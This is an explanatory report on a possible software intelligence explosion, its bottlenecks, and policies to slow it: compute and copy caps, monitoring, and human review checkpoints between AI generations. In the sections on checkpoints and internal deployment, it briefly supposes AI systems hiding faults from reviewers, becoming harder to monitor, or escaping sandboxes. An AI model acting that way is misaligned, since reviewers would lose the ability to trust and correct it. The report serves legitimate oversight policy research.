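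A shortage of data seems more likely to make an intelligence explosion uneven than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first in fields where computers can cheaply check the answers, such as software and mathematics. Progress in messier fields might remain slow. This would still be dangerous if the fast fields included hacking, but full superintelligence would take longer. But an AI system that was extremely good at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, and the slower fields could then catch up.

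### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 99% of a research project instantly and people take a month over the rest, the project still takes a month. The same problem can occur within the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary processes that each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them to nearly nothing, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall, unless AI also began to improve the other process.

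A spurt can also end because there is little left to gain. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can at most double the code's speed on that chip. AI systems will probably be most useful at first for this sort of optimization, where results are easy to check, and less useful for designing new kinds of model.

Full automation would remove the bottlenecks, but explosive growth doesn't strictly require it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) studies software and hardware research together. Chan and colleagues report its finding that growth could in principle become explosive despite the bottlenecks if automation advanced fast enough in both. The theory doesn't settle which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will slow the others, and there are no good data on either.

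Tadepalli tries to get around this lack of data by estimating how quickly AI systems are improving in efficiency (how much work they get out of each chip) and capability (the share of research tasks they can do). In this model, published in October 2026, each has its own version of r, and both versions must be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion to happen.

The efficiency condition is only just met. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted combination of four estimates, only one of which directly measures the cost of running AI systems. That estimate, 1.17 a year, would raise the ratio to 1.36, but it is based on a small number of open models over a short period.

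Measuring capability takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses 96 tasks that skilled people completed while the evaluation organisation METR timed them, and assumes that AI systems can do every task up to a certain length, measured by how long people take, and no longer ones. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli then counts only the 46% of the growth in task length that appears to come from better software, and allows for people and AI being partial substitutes for each other. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above 1.

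To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for these inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency didn't, and in 7% the reverse happened. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect how widely the published estimates vary. The rate of efficiency progress had by far the greatest influence. Explosions occurred in 0% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

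If this is right, hard tasks are less of an obstacle than many people assume. But the capability estimate depends on task length being a good measure of difficulty, and METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear answers, which could fail to reveal weaknesses in research taste. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it may simulate an explosion that limited compute would have prevented.

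### Long training runs

Long training runs would probably slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. In the reference case, three-month generations add about five months to the time it takes to go from 10 to 1,000, but progress still accelerates.

Developers could shorten the wait by improving existing models or training new ones more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far either approach could go. The wait also depends on how companies use the extra efficiency. They could train equally good models in less time or spend the same three months training better ones. In the past they have mostly wanted better models.

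### Is the feedback loop already strong enough?

AI systems already help with AI research, so progress might keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding chips and people today. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to estimate whether it would. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

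Their calculation goes round the loop once. If software becomes 2.7 times as efficient, the index rises by about 6.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to make AI research about 2.7 times as productive, which works out at roughly 15% for each point. (2.7 is the mathematical constant e, which makes the growth rates easier to add up.)

They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining. The real figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research depends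 on compute as well as engineers.

The gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring, because the 9% is an average over a period in which AI systems were becoming more useful. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, for example, each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that the gain per point is rising, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

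Second, the 15% threshold depends on how quickly returns to research diminish. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort grow at the same rate, so r is 1. If r were 1.67, as in the reference case, the threshold would fall to about 9%, the same as their estimate of the actual gain. Because r is so uncertain, the data don't rule out that the loop is already close to sustaining itself. Even if the loop is weak today, the reference case could still hold, because it starts only when automation is complete.

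### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI systems would progress from coding assistants to independent developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

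The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before AI systems wrote most of the code at leading companies.

Many participants thought outsiders might not see a fast transition coming. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for keeping such models internal was that releasing them would help competitors. Ten participants also mentioned limited compute, since chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. Others argued that companies can't hold back their best products because they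 need revenue to keep investors happy.

Most published forecasts are about when AI will automate research, not how fast progress will be afterwards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, moved its expected dates slightly earlier in its update for the second quarter of 2026. Someone could accept both forecasts and still expect a slow transition because of compute limits or diminishing returns.

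In an August 2025 METR survey, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. A tripling is much less than the tenfold pace the reference case reaches after 18 months. But these forecasts include the chance that AI won't have automated research by 2029, so they don't show what the same people would expect if it had. They are also more than a year old.

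Nathan Lambert's *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, makes the sceptical case that Greenblatt was answering. Lambert expects AI to become reliable at many tasks it can now barely do, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. Software engineers would have much better tools but face largely the same constraints. AI systems have since beaten human experts at some narrow research problems, which counts against part of his view. His point about constraints is stronger, because doing each task better doesn't by itself provide more chips or shorten an experiment.

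### What to assume when choosing an intervention

A reasonable working assumption is that software progress has about a 50% chance of accelerating without more chips once AI systems can do all of AI research. This is close to Forethought's estimate, and the evidence on r and compute is too weak to justify moving far from it. A fast transition by any particular date is less likely, because full automation has to come first.

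An even chance of something this dangerous justifies preparing for it. But the reference case alone is not enough for choosing an intervention. Evaluators can also check how a measure would perform if r were 1.07 and the passage from 10 to 1,000 took 27 months, and if progress began with a six-week jump and then slowed. A measure that helps in all three cases is a better choice than one that works very well in only one.

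Most interventions work by strengthening a friction that already exists, so how well they work depends on which friction matters most:

| Friction | How an intervention could strengthen it | When this would do little |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Limit the number of AI copies, so that labour can't keep growing as ideas get harder to find | Experiments already limit progress, so extra copies add little anyway |
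| Compute for experiments | Limit the chips available for AI research | AI systems can replace most large experiments with careful thought and small tests |
| Data | Restrict AI systems from creating training material for their successors | Existing data and human-made practice problems are sufficient |
| Tasks that resist automation | Reserve certain research tasks or decisions for people | People approve whatever the AI systems recommend |
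| Long training runs | Require a minimum time between generations | Most gains come from improving the same model |

The first two rows show why uncertainty about compute matters. If AI labour can easily replace experiments, limiting the number of copies is the stronger measure. If it can't, losing half its copies would hardly slow a company down, but losing half its experimental compute would slow it a lot. Until there is better evidence, limiting both is safer than limiting only one.

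Pauses and speed limits slow progress directly, so using them doesn't require knowing which friction matters most. However, chips and ideas can build up while they are in force. Agreements between companies or governments can stop a competitor from avoiding a friction that everyone else has accepted, though they don't add one of their own.

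## Limiting the compute and copies used for AI research

A company may need years to hire and train a thousand good researchers. Once it has one AI system that can do their work, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Even at the current rate of efficiency gains, they expect this workforce to grow 100-fold within months or years without any new chips. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

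A government, or the company itself, could limit this workforce in four ways. It could limit the chips used to run the AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train new models. It could also limit the number of copies doing research at the same time, or total AI labour, meaning the number of copies multiplied by how much work each one does. Finally, it could limit the computation used in any single training run. These limits have very different effects on the speed of AI progress.

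### The four limits in the reference case

Without any limit, the pace in the reference case is 1.5·A^0.4, and software efficiency takes 6.7 months to go from 10 to 1,000. Halving the research chips halves the pace at every level of A:

dA/dt = 0.75 · A^1.4

time from 10 to 1,000 = (10^(−0.4) − 1,000^(−0.4)) / (0.4 × 0.75) ≈ 1.1 years

That is about 13 months, twice as long as before. The exponent hasn't changed, so progress still accelerates.

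Now suppose that the company keeps all its chips but has to hold total AI labour at the level it had when research became fully automated. Better software no longer adds to the workforce, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. The pace becomes 1.5·A^(−0.6), which falls as A rises:

dA/dt = 1.5 · A^0.4

time from 10 to 1,000 = (1,000^0.6 − 10^0.6) / (0.6 × 1.5) ≈ 66 years

The second limit is much stronger because it removes the feedback loop, whereas halving the chips only slows it. By the time A reaches 1,000, ideas are 63 times as hard to find as at the start. A company with half its chips then has 500 times its original AI labour to look for them, while a company with constant labour has only what it started with. The 66 years also depend on when the limit begins. If it began when A reached 10, the company would keep ten times as much labour and the passage would take 6.6 years.

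| Limit | Time for A to go from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 months |
| Half as many research chips | 13 months |
| Constant number of copies, each as productive as at the start | 66 years |
| Constant number of copies, with half of the gains in A going into better copies | 4.9 years |
| Constant number of copies, with all of the gains going into better copies | 6.7 months |
| Constant total AI labour | 66 years |
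| Constant size of training runs | 6.7 months |

The effect of a limit on copies depends on how the company uses better software. If the company only uses it to run each copy on less compute, a constant number of copies means constant labour, so the limit is as strong as a limit on labour. If the company uses it to make each copy proportionally more productive, total labour grows exactly as it would have without the limit. The row between these two cases assumes that a hundredfold gain in A makes each copy ten times as productive. A limit on copies gives the company a strong reason to make each copy more productive.

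A limit on the size of training runs makes no difference in the reference case because the equation has no term for it. As software improves, a training run of the same size produces a better model. To keep models from improving, a regulator would have to cut the permitted size 100-fold as A rose from 10 to 1,000. In reality the limit would probably slow progress somewhat, since developers can test some ideas only in very large runs.

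The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) criticises limits that restrict research compute to a constant percentage, because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The reference case has the same problem. If a company halves its research chips at full automation, it takes 12 months longer to reach an A of 10, and 6.7 months longer to get from 10 to 1,000. The last tenfold gain, where the danger is probably greatest, takes 1.9 months longer. Holding labour constant instead adds more time at each successive stage, with about 3 years added from 1 to 10, 13 years from 10 to 100, and 53 years from 100 to 1,000.

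### Why total labour is hard to limit

An inspector can count chips, but also has to know how efficient the software is (A) to work out how much AI labour they supply. If A rises to 1,000 and labour has to stay constant, a company that began with 100,000 research chips may use only 100 of them. If the inspector mistakenly estimates A at 500, the company may use 200, which doubles its labour and its pace.

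Nobody can measure AI labour that accurately yet. Chan and colleagues' highest estimate for OpenAI is 100 times their lowest, because they put a researcher's working day at anywhere from 50,000 to 5 million tokens. Efficiency also improves faster on some tasks than on others. They cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better chips. A regulator that measured efficiency on a slowly improving task could permit far more labour than it intended.

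A measure of AI labour also has to account for quality. If a new model finds in one attempt what the old one found in ten, one copy does the work of ten. Token counts don't reflect this gain, since the new model might use fewer tokens.

A less strict limit would let AI labour grow, but only fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli suggests a similar policy, capping efficiency progress to keep r at or below 1. If r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, the cap would have to reduce it by only about 6%. In the reference case, where r is 1.67, the reduction would have to be 40%. How demanding the policy is therefore depends on the value of r, which nobody knows well.

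A regulator could get the same result by reducing research chips gradually. In the reference case, a company would have to cut them to 40% of the original number by the time A reached 10, and to about 6% by the time A reached 1,000. The pace would then stay at 1.5 a year, and A would take 37 months to rise from 10 to 1,000. This also requires an estimate of A, but errors in the estimate matter less than they do when labour has to stay constant. Underestimating A by half would leave the company with about 1.3 times as many chips as intended, instead of twice as many.

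### If copies duplicate each other's work

These results all assume that λ is 1, meaning that AI researchers never duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, halving compute makes everything take only 1.4 times as long (the square root of 2). With β at 0.3, so that r is still 1.67, the passage from 10 to 1,000 would take a little over 21 months instead of 15. Doubling the time would require cutting compute to a quarter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, also sets λ to 0.5, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

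*Agreements Have a Clock* also assumes that the total stock of chips doubles every six months. If so, a rule that halves the share of chips used for research would allow the original number of research chips again six months later. An absolute limit on the number of research chips would not loosen as the stock grows.

Companies might also learn to waste less effort by coordinating their AI agents better. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested teams of agents on tasks that included writing GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. When agents shared what they had learned and took specialised roles, their kernels ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those written by agents working independently. These gains are modest and come from a narrow kind of task, but a company that isn't allowed to run more copies would have good reason to look for larger gains.

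There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds such a limit to the usual growth model. If the limit were a million researchers, reducing the number of AI copies from 20 million to 10 million would not slow research.

### If experiments are the bottleneck

When compute for experiments is scarce, the effect of a limit depends on whether it removes chips that run AI copies or chips that run experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on whether AI labour can replace experiments. If the truth is in between, with labour counting for, for example, one third of research effort and experiments for two thirds, halving only the number of copies would make progress take 1.26 times as long. Halving only the compute for experiments would make it take 1.59 times as long, and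 halving both would double the time.

A limit on total research compute covers both uses, so nobody has to guess which matters more, and a company can't escape the limit by moving chips from one to the other.

However, much past research needed little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used to train two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original research on each had used. About half would still have been possible under a limit of either eight H100 chips or the total computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

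This is good evidence that a cap wouldn't make most individual ideas impossible to discover, but weaker evidence about how quickly a company could discover them. Barnett checked whether each improvement fitted under the cap by itself, but a company with eight chips would have to use them both to develop all the improvements and to run its AI researchers. His figures also leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully.

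Compute requirements are also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among improvements that needed a significant amount of computation. If the trends continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. Caps near that level could slow progress, though they would be 1% to 10% of what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

Barnett also distinguishes a cap on hardware from a cap on the total number of calculations. Nine of the 36 improvements needed very few calculations, but some of them needed many chips running together for a short time. A cap on hardware could prevent such work, even though a cap on calculations would hardly affect it.

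### A cap, a tax and a backstop

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, asks how governments should slow AI down if they ever decide to, and is unsure whether they should. For catastrophic risks and a software intelligence explosion, he proposes three restrictions:

1. A hard cap on the total compute each company uses for research and development.
2. A tax on research compute below the cap, with a rate that rises as the company uses more. Small developers would pay nothing.
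3. A separate cap on the size of any single training run, as a backstop.

Calero focuses on total research compute because final training runs account for only about 10% of it, though this figure comes mainly from one company in one year. Restricting training runs alone would leave the rest available for work on better algorithms. He still wants the backstop on training runs, because otherwise a company could use its whole allowance on one enormous run. The backstop would also take effect sooner, since limits on research take time to affect the resulting models.

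Whether a cap or a tax is better depends partly on how harm increases with the amount of research. If passing a certain point could cause a catastrophe, Calero prefers a cap, because it controls the amount of research directly. A government that wanted to prevent training runs above 10^27 calculations would struggle to find a tax rate that did this. If harm increases gradually, as it may when jobs and institutions have to adapt, he prefers a tax. Companies would keep doing the research they valued most, and the government could spend the revenue on preparation. The policy's cost to the industry would also be more predictable than under a cap.

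In an intelligence explosion, limiting research compute would depend mainly on the cap. Companies would be willing to pay more for compute as it became more productive, so a tax would restrain them less just as progress was speeding up. Calero sees this partly as an advantage, because it relieves some of the pressure that builds up during a slowdown. But he also notes that the companies willing to pay the most might be the ones causing the most danger, which is especially likely if the concern is a software feedback loop.

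Calero would let the cap rise over time and give a company a larger allowance if regulators approved its safety case, a documented argument that the company can manage faster progress. This would reward companies for safety research but also give them a reason to exaggerate how safe they are, so regulators would need to be able to judge the evidence themselves.

The period over which a regulator counts compute also matters. A company with a yearly allowance equal to half its normal use could save it for the critical window, then do research at full speed for six of the window's 6.7 months. Monthly budgets, which Barnett mentions as one option, would prevent most of this.

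The AI Futures Project would limit research compute indirectly. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. Because safety research can also improve capabilities, the AI Futures Project treats it as equivalent to another 5%, for a total of 10%. For a company that previously used half its compute for capability research, this would be a fivefold cut, and the passage in the reference case would take almost three years.

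Requiring companies to serve customers would let them keep earning money from their chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also wants to move resources from dangerous automated research into safety work and wider use of AI, but only after that research passes a set threshold. A ban on new data centres would reduce both research and ordinary use.

The AI Futures Project also notes that compute rules would be harder for a government to abuse than case-by-case judgements of risk, because the same limits apply to every leading company. But Calero points out that an equal cap would hold back only the leaders, so others could catch up. This would reduce the danger of one company getting far ahead but increase the number of companies with dangerous systems.

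### How companies could get round the limits

A company under a copy limit could replace its copies with fewer, more capable ones. This would show up as each copy completing longer or harder research tasks while the number of copies stays the same or falls. A limit on research chips would still apply to the more capable copies, but it wouldn't stop them from doing more research with each chip.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed limiting quality directly, by requiring companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the reference case, if the company used its original model for the first nine months and nine-month-old software after that, A would take a little over two years to go from 10 to 1,000. Unlike a constant cut in compute, this rule has its greatest effect when progress is fastest. It would be weaker if companies could use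 new software to run the old models with less compute. Auditors would also have to tell AI research apart from other uses.

Companies could also run each copy faster. If better software frees half of the chips that the copies use, the company could use those chips to run every copy twice as fast. The number of copies wouldn't change, but each would produce more tokens a day, so auditors could look for a rise in total tokens. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes limiting how much computation an AI system can do in a given time while running, and also capping the computation that goes into the model. The limit on running computation would restrict speed, but more capable copies could still achieve more with the same computation.

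Relabelling research as deployment would be harder to detect. A company could record an experiment as a service to customers, or pay another firm to generate training data and send it back. It could also learn from its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Calero suggests counting any work as research if the company controls or pays for the compute and the results help its research.

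Calero also proposes a rough check: subtract the compute used for customers from the company's total and compare the remainder with its reported research. Suppose a company has a million chips and reports using 700,000 for customers and 100,000 for research. It would have to explain the other 200,000. But if it falsely reported 900,000 for customers, no chips would be unaccounted for. Auditors would then have to compare the reported customer use with customer traffic and payments. Heavy computation with few paying customers would be a sign of hidden research. A very large training run would be harder to pass off as customer use, which is another reason for Calero's backstop.

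Finally, a company could split itself into several firms, each with its own allowance. Shared owners, staff or code would be among the signs of this, and Calero says the rules would have to count related firms together. The AI Futures Project would give outside auditors about as much access as trusted employees have, and thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

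If software efficiency keeps rising at the old rate after a company cuts its research compute, the company may be cheating, or it may have complied with a limit on something it didn't need, such as copies that were waiting for experiments to finish. Auditors could tell which by checking what the chips taken off research are doing now. If they are idle or serving customers, stricter inspection won't help, and the regulator will have to limit something else.

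## Requiring human decisions between AI generations

A checkpoint is a decision that people must make before a new AI system trains its successor or starts doing research. AI developers also use the word for a saved copy of a model, which is a different meaning. Cutting a company's research compute slows progress by the same factor at every stage, whereas a checkpoint adds a fixed amount of time to each generation. That delay has little effect while a generation takes six months, but a large one once a generation takes a day.

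### Where the checkpoint goes and what triggers it

Safety testing has traditionally come just before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is too late, because a company's own use of a system could already pose unacceptable risks. Testing at that point is also too late to slow the feedback loop, since a company can use a system to build the next one without releasing it. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months.

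A checkpoint could come before the next training run or before the new system starts on research. In the LessWrong forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers the second option. The developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) and then wait a fixed number of days. During that time it could test the model and keep training it, but not use it for anything else. annawang doesn't want to block training as well, because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and better algorithms would accumulate unused.

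A checkpoint triggered only by new models would miss the changes companies keep making to existing ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change was big enough to require a new assessment. Under annawang's proposal, the wait applies as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a series of small changes can trigger it. Models below a minimum level of capability are exempt.

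It is hard to measure how much more capable one AI system is than another. OpenAI has proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains matter a great deal for AI research, so perplexity alone would be a poor basis for the limits.

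Kwon and Casper discuss triggers that don't depend on measuring capability. A rule could apply once a company relies on a system for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, but regulators would mostly have to take the company's word for this. A limit on the total compute used to run the system would be easier to verify but might be a poor measure of risk. A regulator could reasonably combine a capability trigger with a compute limit, so that a system still gets reviewed eventually if its developer underestimates its capability.

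### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These people know the systems well, but the leaders who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position.

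Outsiders would be more independent. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring accredited auditors or public bodies to evaluate AI systems before companies use them internally. They also warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing research at every company except one it favours. Setting the same minimum review time for every company would make this harder, though a government could still judge some companies' evidence more strictly.

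Reviewers need evidence about the system the company will use. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which are meant to comply with any request. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems may be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Reviewers can learn little about how the internal version will behave by testing the public one, which has safeguards and limited tools. They need to approve a particular model together with its tools and permissions, and to review it again if these change.

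One possible source of evidence is OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, a method that replays earlier conversations with a new model to see how it would have responded. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of how often models misbehave, and that the method also works for tasks involving tools and for assessing risk before internal use. But the earlier conversations were with less capable systems, so they may contain few opportunities for misbehaviour that only a more capable system could manage.

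Reviewers also need to know whether anyone would notice if the system misbehaved later. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing its first capability limit to focus on this, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any leading reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

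### How long it takes, and what happens if nobody decides

annawang proposes a minimum wait of 10 days, possibly rising to 90, because some problems take longer to find as systems improve. Examples are problems that appear only when many AI systems work together, or during very long tasks. Current practice is between these two figures. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent about three of those weeks on active evaluation. One month is therefore a realistic length for a review of today's systems, though perhaps not of much more capable ones.

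Requiring both a minimum review time and good evidence works better than requiring either alone. A company could meet a minimum time by leaving the system untouched for a month and then approving it without a good review. If only evidence were required, AI systems could produce the documents in an afternoon, and people would be under pressure to sign them just as quickly.

If the reviewers reach no decision, the safer default is to bar the company from using the new system. OpenAI already has software that could enforce this. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes OpenAI's Control Room, which gives each research job an ID and checks that the job is authorised before a model can produce any output. Jobs in which AI agents act must be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, the models can't run. The same system could keep a new model from doing research until the reviewers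 had approved it, although a company that controls the software could also remove the restriction.

A draft bill backed by Anthropic has the opposite default. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, a release would go ahead unless the US Department of Commerce convinced a federal judge to stop it. This protects companies from arbitrary delays, but it would work badly if each generation took only days, because the next one could be finished before the court had read the evidence.

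A default of "no" also needs an exception for emergencies. If an AI system is already causing damage, a newly trained one might be the best way to stop it. annawang would let the auditor approve one named version early, for that incident only, and have a public body confirm or revoke the approval afterwards.

### How much time reviews add

Suppose the first generation takes 6 months, the next takes 3, the next takes 1.5, and so on. Ten generations take 12 months, and the last five take only 11 days. The table shows what happens if research stops for a review after each generation.

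| Length of each review | First five generations | Last five generations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 11.6 months | 11 days | 12 months |
| 10 days | 13.3 months | 2 months | 15.3 months |
| 1 month | 16.6 months | 5.4 months | 22 months |
| 90 days | 26.4 months | 15.2 months | 41.6 months |

Month-long reviews add five months to each half, making the first half 1.4 times as long and the second half 15 times as long. If λ is 1, halving research compute would double the length of both halves, which would add 11.6 months to the first half but only 11 days to the second, when people would most need the time.

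Without reviews, even infinitely many generations would take no more than 12 months. Month-long reviews would limit a company to at most one generation a month, however good its AI systems become. This minimum generation time rules out a vertical asymptote, by Ord's theorem, though progress could still be dangerously fast.

The benefit also depends on what the older AI systems do during a review. In the version of the reference case with three-month generations, software efficiency takes about 12 months to go from 10 to 1,000. Adding a one-month review after each generation extends this to about 16 months if all research stops during the reviews. If the previous generation keeps doing research during the reviews and a new generation arrives every four months, the reviews add just three weeks. The improvements made during each review go into the next system, and the system that passes 1,000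 is about 12 times as efficient as its predecessor.

annawang's proposal would have much the same weakness, because it lets older models keep working and training continue. It would still give people time to test each system before relying on it, which is valuable in itself. But a regulator that wants to slow progress, and not only to make each step safer, would also have to restrict research during the review.

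### Keeping people inside the research loop

People can also slow the loop by continuing to do part of the research, such as deciding which experiments to run. Suppose that these human steps take up 10% of the original cycle and never get faster. If AI makes everything else s times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by this factor:

total speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

Making the AI steps 10 times as fast speeds up the cycle 5.3 times, and making them 100 times as fast speeds it up 9.2 times. The overall speedup can never exceed tenfold, however fast the AI steps become. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

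Even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, so it matters a lot how much of the work people keep. Human steps that took up 25% of the original cycle would limit the speed-up to fourfold. This limit applies only to how quickly the cycles follow one another, so progress could speed up by more than tenfold if each cycle produced a bigger improvement than before.

The limit is also easy to weaken. Once AI systems do their share 100 times as fast, the human steps take up 92% of the cycle, so anyone trying to save time will start there. Halving the time people take would raise the maximum speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold. A company might do this with good intentions, for example by giving its staff better tools, and still remove much of the protection.

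### How checkpoints could fail

A developer could put more changes into each generation to have fewer reviews. In the example above, the last five generations take 5.4 months with month-long reviews. If the developer combined them into one, it would lose the help of the four systems in between, so the work would take about 28 days instead of 11. But it would need only one review, and the total time would be less than two months.

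Combining generations is also dangerous in itself, because it replaces five small steps with one large one. This danger is the main reason to trigger checkpoints by capability gained. The developer would then have to stop for review five times during the large step.

Reviewers might also approve systems they don't understand. With three-month generations in the reference case, the AI systems that bring software efficiency to about 1,000 do roughly 177 times as much work per generation as the first ones did. Reviewers would still have only a month to assess the results. They could ask AI systems for help, but those systems might miss the same faults or even hide them.

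A checkpoint is most useful while reviewers can still give informed reasons for rejecting a system. After that, it still adds time, but approval is no longer good evidence that the system is safe. A sensible rule would require reviewers to explain in their own words why a system is safe enough to use, and would reject the system if they could not. This could delay some harmless systems, which seems acceptable during the critical window.

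Competition is probably the biggest threat to voluntary checkpoints. In the example, a rival without reviews finishes its tenth generation after 12 months, by which time a company that spends a month on each review has approved only its second. Few companies would accept being that far behind for long, and shortening the reviews would be the easiest way to catch up.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about its decision to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, and that it now wants common standards. A legal minimum review time would reduce the temptation to rush or skip review, but only for companies subject to the law.

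### What companies and laws require before internal use

By late 2026, OpenAI required something close to a checkpoint. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee may take part in these decisions. OpenAI says its requirements have slowed the release of new models.

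However, the research stage already includes using models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Isolation makes it harder for a model to escape, but the model might still help to build its successor before the review for internal deployment. The safety cases that Control Room requires could close this gap if people assess each new model afresh instead of reusing an approval for the same kind of job. OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, but they will assess them and publish findings, not approve each generation.

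The law is weaker. The table summarises the main American and European rules and proposals that Kwon and Casper examined in January 2026.

| Rule | What it requires for internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Review risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state confidential summaries every quarter | No definition of "extensively" |
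| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration of the developer every two years | Registration identifies the company but not its internal systems |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life | The company judges whether a change is big enough for a new assessment |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill | Give the government code, training data and model weights on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment covers only systems that leave the developer's control |

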